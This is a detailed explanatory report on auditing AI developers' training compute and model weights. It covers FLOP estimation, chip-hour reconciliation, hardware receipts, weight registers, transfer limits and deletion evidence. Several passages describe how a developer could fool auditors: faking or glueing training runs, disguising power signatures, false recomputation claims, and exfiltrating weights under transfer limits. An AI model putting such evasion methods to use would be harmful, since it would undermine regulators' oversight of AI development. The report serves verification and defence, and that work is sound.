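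An auditor could also wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the threshold. If the developer repeated the forward pass to save memory, its chips executed 11.2 × 10²⁴ operations in the final run. An auditor who took that figure from the chips' counters would report a total above 10²⁵ even without counting the synthetic text.

### What each record shows

The *scheduler* is the program that assigns jobs to chips. Its log typically shows who submitted each job, how many chips it received, and when it started and stopped. The log therefore provides the first two numbers in the hardware formula. But it counts all the chips allocated to a job, whether or not the job kept them busy. The person who submits a job also types in its name, which can be anything they choose.

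Hardware failures complicate the log slightly. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has one about every 30 minutes. The job usually restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats some work. The hardware-based estimate includes this repeated work, but the model-based one doesn't. The effect seems small. During the training of Llama 3, failures about every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

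*Chip counters* can show how heavily the chips were used, but the most familiar one, "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, is misleading here. It measures the share of time the chip was running any program, so a chip that spends most of a second waiting for data can still show 100%. If the counters in the first example showed 98%, an auditor who used that number would get 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵. She needs the more detailed counters that measure activity in the chip's arithmetic units, and those include recomputation.

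Counters also can't divide a chip's utilisation between two jobs running on it at the same time, as Erben and colleagues point out. The Commission's exceptions require this division if, for example, the chip trains a reward model alongside the main model. The hardware method is more practical for regulators who want a single total, but it becomes less useful the more exceptions the rules contain.

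*Cloud bills* show what type of chip the developer rented, how many and for how long, but they usually include hours when reserved chips stood idle. Cloud providers also have records of how data moved between chips, which can help distinguish a large training run from other work. Erben and colleagues think that even with these records, provider data gives only an upper bound on the size of a run. A developer could also spread its work over several providers, so that none of them sees the whole job.

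*Power meters* record energy, which an auditor has to convert into chip-hours. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, so that the 25 million chip-hours in the first example use 35 gigawatt-hours. An auditor who assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip would infer 29 million chip-hours, and one who assumed 1.6 kilowatts would infer 22 million. The weather also affects how much power the cooling needs, and the meter may record energy used by other equipment in the building. Meters are still useful because their errors don't depend on how the developer labels its jobs or counts its tokens.

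An auditor would have to estimate FLOP from these records, because none of them contains a figure she can just copy. She could take the chips and hours from the scheduler, check them against the cloud bill and the meter, and get utilisation from detailed counters. Training logs and a checkpoint would give her the inputs for the model-based estimate. She could separately compare all the jobs with the developer's total capacity, which can reveal work that no estimate for a single model would include.

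### Would two auditors get the same number?

Two competent auditors with complete records of the 400-billion-parameter run would agree that it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but they might well disagree on the total. One could report 3.6 × 10²⁵ and the other 4.8 × 10²⁵ only because they understood "utilisation" differently.

The European Commission would probably accept both. It lets developers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the true value is 3.6 × 10²⁵, they can report anything from about 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵. A margin is reasonable, especially since developers may have to report before training ends, but the highest acceptable figure is almost twice the lowest. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could be within the margin even if the true figure is above the threshold.

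In practice, estimates can vary even more. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work found differences of up to a factor of two. An auditor with internal records should be able to make better estimates, but an outsider who sees a twofold difference can't tell whether the developer is hiding something. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy as evidence of a breach only if it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold.

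The study proposes averaging the two estimates into a single official figure, but its main text recommends the geometric mean and its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. For estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is just above the European threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

A common standard could fix much of this, but Europe doesn't have one yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission hadn't asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models. The Commission instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice. A standard would also need frequent revision, because training methods change quickly and the Commission expects its list of exceptions to change with them.

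Current rules can therefore identify models far above a threshold, but they can't give one reproducible number. Auditors who disagree about the total could still agree on individual components if developers reported each one separately. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that explains every estimate and exemption. For the second invented model, one auditor might include the abandoned run and the other leave it out, but both could check that it took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator could then apply its own rules to the list.

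## Can reported compute be reconciled with the capacity available?

In *compute accounting*, an auditor compares the jobs a developer has declared with the total capacity of its chips. If a large training run is missing from the records, the chip-hours it used should show up as a gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the operator of a data centre has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors already count chips, and the subtraction is easy. Confirming what the chips did is harder, and most methods for doing so are designs or small trials.

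Many of these designs come from research on treaties, in which one government checks another that may be trying hard to cheat. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the designs would also work for domestic regulation. A company's auditor has an easier job in one respect, because she may be allowed to read code and records that no government would show a rival.

### The balance for one quarter

Suppose an invented developer owns 12,000 chips and rents another 8,000 for a quarter of 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

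| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Owned chips: 12,000 × 2,160 hours | 25.92 |
| Rented chips: 8,000 × 2,160 hours | 17.28 |
| **Available** | **43.20** |
| Subtract one large training run | − 20.0 |
| Subtract answering customers' requests | − 14.0 |
| Subtract experiments and fine-tuning | − 4.4 |
| Subtract repairs and other downtime | − 1.4 |
| Subtract idle time | − 2.2 |
| **Residual** | **1.2** |

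The records explain 42.0 million chip-hours and leave 1.2 million, or 2.8%, unexplained.

The top of the table needs dates as well as numbers. A chip that arrives on day 60 supplies only 720 hours, so counting it for the full quarter would create a false residual of 1,440 hours. If the developer sublets chips to another company, the auditor should subtract those hours and confirm them with the tenant.

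A developer could label any leftover hours "idle", so the auditor should accept an hour as idle only with separate evidence, such as a power reading that shows the chip was at rest. But a high idle figure alone shouldn't make her suspicious. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 155,410 AI chips at the Chinese company Alibaba, where operators could allocate only 68% of capacity until a new system raised this to 93%.

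How the missing hours are spread across chips also matters. A residual of 1.2 million chip-hours equals 556 chips running for a full quarter, or all 20,000 running for 60 hours. If every chip is missing a few minutes between jobs, the scheduler probably doesn't log job startup time. If 556 particular chips have blank logs for 90 days, the auditor needs to see those chips and their power readings.

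### How many chips were there?

Inspectors can count a developer's chips by visiting its data centres and checking the serial numbers of a random sample against the inventory. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate such visits as established and highly effective, though costly. Their paper concerns American export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS's records of total chip shipments to a customer don't show how many chips are in a building today. BIS already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from one category of approved data centre operators, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could extend this requirement to others.

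Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, which stood in for real ones that had already left. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work, examine the labels for tampering and verify the identity of the people showing them around.

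For rented chips, the auditor can ask the cloud provider. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which a provider would:

1. Collect the logs of which chips it allocated to each customer, along with billing and usage records.
2. Calculate each customer's compute from the number of chips, the time they were active, their peak rate and their utilisation.
3. Add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours it billed.
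4. Report the results twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor.

They label this idea "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses it to verify export controls, and expect it to be moderately effective. One weakness is that the provider carries out all four steps, so an auditor who wants independent evidence should check some of the allocation logs herself. A chip-hour balance doesn't require the provider's estimate of utilisation, which may be based on an assumed default figure.

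A developer can divide its work between providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. An auditor of a single developer can start more simply by listing every provider the developer paid and writing to each one. That would miss chips that another company rented on the developer's behalf.

A provider also cannot properly bill for more compute than its machines can deliver, a limit Li and colleagues call the Physical Upper Bound Principle. They applied it to ten servers in Zhangjiang, China, measuring different kinds of chip in a common unit based on Nvidia's H100. The servers were rated at 59.5 units in total, so they could deliver at most 42,840 unit-hours in 720 hours. The paper multiplies this by 78%, which gives about 33,400 unit-hours. The operator had billed 33,000.

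The bill passes the test, but all the figures came from the operator's own records, so the trial showed only that those records were consistent with one another. The test is also better at detecting a provider that overbills than a developer that hides a job, because leaving a job off the bill lowers the total. To rule out hidden work on those ten servers, an auditor would have to account for the 9,840 unit-hours between the bill and the ceiling.

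Converting chips into a common unit can introduce errors. For AMD's MI300X, Li and colleagues found a 74% difference between the value they calibrated in practice and the one they projected from the manufacturer's datasheet. Keeping a separate balance for each type of chip would be safer.

Some governments already inspect compute on a large scale. According to Li and colleagues, Chinese operators report their capacity every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and data-traffic meters. These reports cover how much computing the machines could do, so they would help auditors check the available capacity but not the jobs run on it.

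### Did the declared jobs take place?

A developer could try to hide a secret training run by listing a fictitious one of the same size. An auditor can test for this by repeating small parts of the declared run:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and everything else needed to repeat the work, including the data, the settings and the random numbers.
2. Afterwards, the auditor picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
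3. On computers that both sides trust, she starts from the first checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training and sees whether she arrives at the second.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that hadn't been formally peer reviewed, applies the same idea to other computing work. To check that a model answered customers' requests, the auditor reruns a random sample of them. To check a physics simulation, she reruns the steps between two saved states.

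Suppose the hypothetical training run has 10,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer faked one in twenty. If the auditor reruns 60 segments chosen at random, she has a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. This takes 0.6% of the original compute, but for a run of 20 million chip-hours that is still 120,000 chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for a day.

Random samples are much less useful against *glueing*, in which a developer presents two real training runs as one long one. Nearly every segment would repeat correctly because only the join would be false. A sample of 60 segments would have a 0.6% chance of including the join. Baker and colleagues recommend instead testing every segment with a method that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

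A developer might also construct data that leads to a checkpoint it has chosen in advance. One defence is to make the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose them. Another is to test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a real one would. Baker and colleagues report that limited experiments support some of these defences, but that it isn't clear which combination would be enough. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

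Even an honest run may not repeat exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The auditor has to know how much variation is normal before calling a mismatch suspicious. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. They think exact repetition is feasible for customers' requests if the developer reuses the same random numbers, keeps the same requests grouped together and uses whole-number arithmetic.

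### How much computing did each job need?

Repeating part of a job can confirm its result without confirming how long it took. If the developer reports 20 million chip-hours for a run that took 18 million, it can use the other 2 million for something else without changing the gap between reported compute and available capacity.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways a developer could overstate the compute a job used. It could claim to have done the same work more often than it did, which an auditor can check by looking for duplicates. It could declare many customer requests whose answers it could predict without running the full model, so the auditor can ask for the model's intermediate results. It could also submit code that contains calculations its chips never performed. This is the hardest method to detect, because someone has to work out which calculations were unnecessary.

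A job can legitimately use more computing than its size suggests if it recomputes results to save memory. But a developer could also give recomputation as a false explanation. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an auditor who attributes the difference to recomputation may be misled.

Sensors outside the chips could help, but they cannot directly measure the work done. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% and has no simple relationship to power use, so Baker and colleagues propose three indirect methods.

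The simplest assumes that the developer ran its jobs efficiently. Electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active, and the auditor calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = operations the job needed ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The invented training run used 20 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it needed about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, she can account for only 16 million chip-hours, which leaves 4 million unexplained. She has reason to assume a high figure, because if she assumed a low one, the developer could run the job faster than she expected and use the saved time for other work. But an honest company with less skilled engineers would fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that developers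 achieve in practice, and helping slower companies to reach it.

Alternatively, the auditor could estimate from power readings how many operations the chips performed, then compare this with the number the declared jobs needed. She has to decide in advance how much recomputation to allow for. If the developer repeated the whole forward pass, its chips performed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an auditor who allowed for no recomputation would find about 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained. If she allowed for a full repeat and the developer did none, the developer could hide almost the same amount, which is close to the European threshold for systemic risk. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on a maximum ratio. Banning recomputation would remove the problem but make training much less efficient. The method is better suited to checking the compute used to answer customers' requests, because answering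 them normally involves no recomputation.

Converting power into operations is also difficult. A chip's energy efficiency depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data it moves and how hot it gets. Meta, for instance, noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

The third method uses patterns in the readings. A job's power use and data traffic rise and fall in a characteristic way, so the auditor can run the declared job on similar chips and check whether the sensors recorded the same pattern. To reduce the work, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector with access to the code watch an approved job, record its pattern, and return only if later readings look different.

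Some experimental evidence supports this. Li and colleagues cite a test in which power measurements from outside Nvidia H200 chips distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. However, a developer with something to hide would try to disguise its jobs. Scher and Thiergart think it could disguise training by running it about 20% slower, a delay that a government could easily accept. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a developer might squeeze a declared job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

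All three methods need sensors that the developer can't tamper with. A few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole building, but measuring each chip precisely may require changes to the servers' design. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still had to develop or identify. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

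### Receipts from the hardware

Auditors would not need to estimate utilisation if the hardware could keep a trustworthy count of its own operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, then sign a receipt recording what the chip had processed and how many operations it had used. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key.

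Suppose three chips contribute 3, 4 and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the same result. Their processors could combine the three receipts into one for 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, then replace that receipt with a statement that the result took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The auditor could check the statement without learning the exact total or how the developer had divided the work. The receipts would accompany the results from chip to chip, so she could trace a finished model's compute back to its random starting weights.

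A developer could also use receipts to show that it hadn't carried out a training run above the limit. It would add up the receipts for all its jobs and for idle or disconnected chips, and show that the total matched the capacity of its data centres. If none of the jobs contributed to such a run, no capacity would be left for a secret one.

Petrie and colleagues describe these mechanisms as rough sketches. The processors would have to avoid counting the same work twice when several chips use one intermediate result. There is also no settled way to stop a developer from doing some of the computing elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think solutions are likely, but expect early versions of the devices to also need occasional physical inspections.

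Some parts are closer to use than others. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of certificates that record how a chip produced a result. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the full technology would take two to five years, but that a version engineers could add to existing chips might be ready for testing in less than two. Security is a serious concern in the meantime. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. An auditor who trusted a forged certificate might not look any further, so it could be worse than having no certificate.

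### Chips that nobody has declared

Receipts and sensors work only on chips that have them. If the invented developer had another 5,000 chips in an undeclared building, its residual would still be 1.2 million.

Satellite images may reveal a large data centre, but not one that is underground or looks like an ordinary warehouse. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips than search for buildings, since only a few companies make chips. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

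Reconciling reported compute with capacity would be easier for new chips than for those already sold. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server makers, or through distributors and resellers. There are few large distributors but many small resellers. An auditor could ask the large suppliers what they sold to a developer and compare their answers with the developer's inventory. This wouldn't reveal chips that the developer bought second-hand or through another company.

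A trusted server could also help confirm a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald expect this method to be cheap and highly effective, but it gives little information about chips in transit or in storage.

Employees may know about chips that appear in none of these records. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and a secret data centre would also need builders and maintenance staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in private, so employees could check the parts of the developer's declarations that relate to their own work. Everyone in a relevant job would attend, so the developer couldn't identify a whistleblower from attendance alone. A small, loyal team might still conceal the chips.

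### Checking without taking secrets away

To repeat a training run, an auditor needs the developer's code, data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the run in a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides protect. The auditor would supply and operate the machines, so the developer couldn't tamper with the test. The developer would control the building's communications and check people as they left, so the auditor couldn't take the model. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster.

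Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, is a possible alternative. It lets two parties run an agreed calculation on their combined secret data without showing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot tested a model rather than a record of compute use, but a compute auditor would have to protect the same kinds of secret.

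Customers' requests are harder to handle because they may contain medical or other private information, and some developers promise not to store them. Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor could choose a sample from the requests' hashes, without seeing their contents, and have the developer keep only those requests for a few days. Storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of answering them. But if the developer learned which requests were sampled while still processing them, it could treat them differently.

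An auditor may not need to know what every chip did. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, whereas a much smaller group can answer customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. These chips couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run, so the auditor could exclude their hours without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would take less than a year to introduce with existing technology. However, the restrictions might hinder models that produce images or video, and would become less effective if methods of training across slow connections improved.

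For an ordinary company audit, it may be simplest to let the auditor read the code on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### How large a residual is acceptable?

A residual of 2.8% can be harmless at one company and worrying at another. The table converts the residual into FLOP for the invented developer and for one ten times its size, assuming a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation.

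| | 20,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours | 43.2 million | 432 million |
| Residual chip-hours | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Residual as a share | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Training it could supply | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Enough to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP? | No | Yes |

The larger developer could have trained a model above the European threshold in the chip-hours it can't explain. An auditor therefore needs an absolute limit on unexplained chip-hours. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the total must stay below about 6.9 million, which is 1.6% of the larger developer's capacity.

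The auditor also needs a percentage limit, because 6.9 million chip-hours is 16% of the smaller developer's capacity, and a company that can't explain that much of its chip-hours probably has poor records. She should apply whichever limit is stricter.

The absolute limit depends on what she assumes about the hidden job. If the job used 8-bit numbers, which can double the peak rate, and ran at 60% utilisation, the smaller developer's 1.2 million chip-hours could supply 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure in the table. She would be prudent to use the fastest rate the chips could plausibly reach.

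Residuals can also add up. A developer that left 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained every quarter would pass 10²⁵ in a year and a half, so the auditor should keep a running total. A developer might also combine unexplained hours at a known site with a few chips at a secret one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. The limit may also have to fall over time, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

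A residual above the limit is a reason to investigate, but like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, it doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation or request more intrusive checks. Under a treaty, inspectors might eventually demand that the operator pause some of its chips. A company's auditor can't demand this, but she can qualify her conclusion and publish the size of the residual in FLOP, so readers can see how large a model that much compute could have trained.

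## Can an auditor establish where a model's weights are?

An auditor can check every copy of a model's weights that she knows about, and she can test the controls that should stop people from making others. She can't search storage that the developer doesn't control, so she can't rule out a copy there. Such a copy is a realistic possibility, because *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

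RAND, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for that report. The report sets out five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3 can probably withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees, and one at SL5 could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND wrote the levels for security teams, but many of the measures in them also produce records that an auditor can use.

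### From the first checkpoint to deletion

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights and stores each one in two bytes. A single copy takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. The table shows how the developer handles those weights.

| Step | Record | Custodian | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | Training log and the file's hash | Training storage team | Calculate the hash again and compare |
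| Evaluation | Test report naming the checkpoint | Evaluation team | Match the hash in the report to the file tested |
| Deployment | Release approval and deployment log | Operations team | Calculate hashes on serving machines that the auditor picks |
| Backup | Backup log | Backup administrator | Restore one backup and check its hash |
| Transfer to a cloud partner | Approval, contract and network log | Cloud partner | Ask the partner directly what it holds |
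| Deletion | Deletion order, storage log and record of key destruction | Whoever held the copy | Try to restore the file |

Training produces many files besides the finished model. A developer that saves a checkpoint every two hours during a 1,000-hour run creates 500 of them and probably deletes most within days. The register could list these short-lived files in batches, but checkpoints from late in training need as much protection as the finished model, because one from the last day is nearly as useful to a thief.

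Auditors need to define a "copy" before they can count the copies of a deployed model's weights. A developer may load the same weights onto hundreds of machines to serve its customers, and storage systems often duplicate files automatically in case a disk fails. Without a shared definition, one auditor could count six copies and another six hundred. A sensible rule would be to make one entry for each group of machines under the same custodian and controls, and to record the number of machines in the group.

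After a developer transfers model weights to a cloud partner, the developer's records show only what it sent. The partner may have made backups, so the auditor should ask the partner how many copies it holds, including backups.

### The weight register

No law or standard yet specifies what a weight register must contain. The following entry is invented, but it has the fields an auditor would need.

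| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Model A, version 3 | To link the copy to test reports and releases |
| Ancestry | Fine-tuned from version 2 on 4 May | To find related versions |
| Hash | 64-character SHA-256 value | To recognise an exact copy |
| Signature | Release manager, 5 May | To see who approved the file |
| Location | Storage cluster 2, main data centre | To find and inspect the copy |
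| Encryption-key holder | Security team's key service | To see who could unlock it |
| Approved users | 14 staff and 2 automated services | To compare with actual access |
| Transfers | To cloud partner on 9 May, request 207 | To trace further copies |
| Deletion evidence | None, as the copy is in use | To confirm that retired copies are gone |

*Ancestry* shows which version of a model came from which. Each entry should give the hash of the parent file and describe what the developer did to it. If the developer later withdraws version 2 because it is dangerous, the auditor can find every version made from it. She can check some of these entries herself. Compressing a model with the same program and settings normally gives the same file each time, so she can repeat the compression and compare hashes. Confirming that one model is a fine-tuned version of another takes more work, because she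 has to repeat part of the training.

The release manager signs a model by using a private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that she approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The developer can also set its machines to refuse unsigned weights. An auditor can test this by altering one byte of a harmless test model and trying to load it. But a signature doesn't help the auditor count or locate copies, because a stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original.

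Encryption makes copies harder to recognise, because the same weights encrypted with two different keys produce files with unrelated hashes. RAND expects developers to encrypt stored weights at every security level, so the register should include the hash of each encrypted file as well as the hash of the weights inside it.

The people who manage the storage shouldn't also be able to edit the register, just as a storekeeper shouldn't keep the stock records. At SL2 and above, RAND wants developers to log every sensitive interaction with the weights in a system that lets people add entries but not change them. The auditor can compare this log with the register to look for unregistered copies.

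### Approvals, keys and access

RAND's SL3 measures include *multiparty authorisation*, which prevents one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Suppose an engineer wants to send the weights to a cloud partner. She submits a request with the file's hash, its destination and the reason for sending it, and a colleague from another team has to approve the request before the system allows the transfer.

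To test this control, the auditor should start with the transfers in the network log and look for an approval for each, to catch any made without one. She should also check whether anyone controls two approver accounts, and whether an administrator could switch the rule off without a second person.

Google DeepMind has a similar aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls for limiting the number of people who can access weights unilaterally. Researchers use weights constantly, so the paper proposes building interfaces that let them do their normal work without handling the files, then securing those interfaces. This would also help an auditor, who could concentrate on a few interfaces and the people who can bypass them.

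*Key custody* means control over the keys that decrypt the weights. If the storage team holds the encrypted files and the security team controls the keys, neither can read the weights without the other. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends keeping all keys in a dedicated management system that releases them only after authentication. The auditor should check who administers that system, since encryption gives little protection against an employee who can access both the files and the keys.

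The key system's log can also help an auditor find missing entries in the register. A machine has to obtain the key before it can run encrypted weights, so a request from a machine that isn't in the register may point to an unregistered copy. This doesn't work for a copy that somebody saved in decrypted form.

In an *access review*, the developer checks whether each person on the list of approved users still needs access. Suppose the list has 60 names. Personnel records show that four have left the company, and the access log shows that another nine haven't used the weights for six months. The auditor would expect the developer to remove the four immediately and ask the managers of the other nine to justify their access. She should also check the log for anyone who used the weights but isn't on the list.

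Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer drastically cuts the number of people with access to them, for example to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks restrictive interfaces can significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity. If the developer has published its own limit, an auditor can test whether the developer keeps to it without deciding what the limit should be.

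An auditor needs to know which threats a control is meant to stop. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2 in full and still have employees who could steal the model.

### Twelve copies in the register, thirteen in the scan

RAND's SL2 requires a developer either to prevent unauthorised copies or to search its network for them regularly. Suppose the invented developer's register lists 12 copies of the model on 30 June and a scan of its storage finds 13.

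| Item, at 30 June | Copies |
|---|---|
| Copies in the register | 12 |
| Subtract an offline backup that the scan can't reach | − 1 |
| Add an automatic backup that nobody registered | + 1 |
| **Expected in the scan** | **12** |
| Copies found by the scan | 13 |
| **Residual** | **1** |

The totals differ by only one, but there are three discrepancies: a registered copy that the scan missed and two files that aren't in the register. The auditor therefore has to match individual files.

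She inspects the offline backup in its vault and confirms its hash. She uses the storage system's log to account for the automatic backup, which has the same hash as a registered copy. The remaining file, a 250-gigabyte file on a research server, has a hash that matches nothing in the register. The scan found it by looking for very large files in formats that developers use for weights, as well as for known hashes.

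An engineer says that she compressed the model to a quarter of its size to see whether it would run faster. The auditor can test this explanation in three steps:

1. She repeats the compression from the registered original and compares the hashes.
2. She checks the server's log to see who created the file and who has opened it since.
3. She looks in the network records for large transfers from that server after the file appeared.

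The developer should keep the file that the scan found, and the logs, until the auditor has finished. Deleting the file immediately would make the totals look better, but the auditor couldn't check what it was.

Even if the engineer is telling the truth, she made a readable copy of the weights without approval and nobody noticed until the scan. Others may have done the same, so the auditor should look for similar files and find out why the controls allowed this one. The developer now has 14 known copies, 13 in the scan and one in the vault. It should register both new files. If it no longer needs the compressed version, it should delete that file after registering it and record the evidence.

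The scan covers only the storage systems on the developer's list, so the auditor should compare that list with purchase records, cloud bills and the devices detected by the network equipment. The scan should also include laptops, because SL2 allows weights only on servers. The auditor still can't scan employees' personal accounts or drives at home.

### What a transfer limit adds

Weights are easier to protect because they are large. At SL4, RAND recommends limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, and enforcing the limit in hardware so that an attacker can't remove it by changing the software. If a developer allows 5 gigabytes a day to leave, sending the invented model's 1,000 gigabytes would take 200 days.

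That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The limit covers all routes together, and the developer measures every one. If ten connections each had their own allowance of 5 gigabytes, the transfer would take only 20 days.
- Nobody can carry a copy out on a drive. The developer needs physical security for this, because a network limit has no effect on it.
- A thief needs the full terabyte. The compressed version in the reconciliation would take only 50 days, so the developer should base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.
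- Nobody can raise the limit alone, and no part of the model left before the limit took effect.

A transfer limit gives the developer time to notice a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. If the security team reviews outgoing data every week, at most 35 gigabytes, or 3.5% of the model, can leave between reviews. A thief who sent only 1 gigabyte a day to avoid attention would need almost three years, and the model might be out of date by then.

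RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and that developers could introduce them without much disruption, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate use. The amount of text that a service produces helps to explain the disagreement. If a token takes about four bytes, a limit of 5 gigabytes a day allows 1.25 billion tokens. A popular service could produce more than that, but raising its limit to 100 gigabytes a day would cut the 200 days to 10. Strict limits are therefore more practical for research storage and backups than for the machines that answer customers, which also hold the weights.

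An auditor can test a limit on outgoing data by sending harmless random data through each known route until the system should block it. She can also compare the developer's total for outgoing data with the network provider's traffic records. A large difference might reveal a route that the developer doesn't measure. Under SL4, authorised testers also try to get the weights out.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5, the highest level of security, not yet achievable. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses *data diodes*, which let data pass in only one direction. It would protect a finished model in use, but earlier steps such as training and evaluation would need their own protection.

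Researchers are also developing a standard for SL5 that auditors might eventually apply. More than 50 participants are helping, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. For the lower levels, RAND relies partly on existing American government standards. It uses NIST SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' systems, for SL3 and the strictest FedRAMP requirements for cloud services for SL4. An assessment against either would be useful evidence about a developer's controls, but it wouldn't show how many copies of a model exist.

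### How can a developer prove that it deleted a copy?

When somebody deletes a file, the computer often just marks the space as free and leaves the data there until something overwrites it. Backups may also survive. A "file deleted" message is therefore weak evidence that the weights are gone, and the auditor should ask for the deletion order, the storage system's log and, if the developer destroyed a drive, its serial number. Ideally, she also checks the file's hash just before the deletion, to confirm that the developer is deleting the weights and not a different file.

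Destroying the encryption key can be more effective than finding and deleting every backup. Once the developer destroys every copy of the key, nobody can practically read the file encrypted with it or any encrypted backup of that file, including forgotten ones. Each registered copy needs a separate key, because otherwise the developer couldn't retire one without losing the others.

Destroying the key to encrypted weights makes them unreadable only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted version of the weights. RAND's SL5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any other way to retrieve a key. This policy makes destroying a key more convincing evidence, but it also means that a developer could lose a valuable model by accident.

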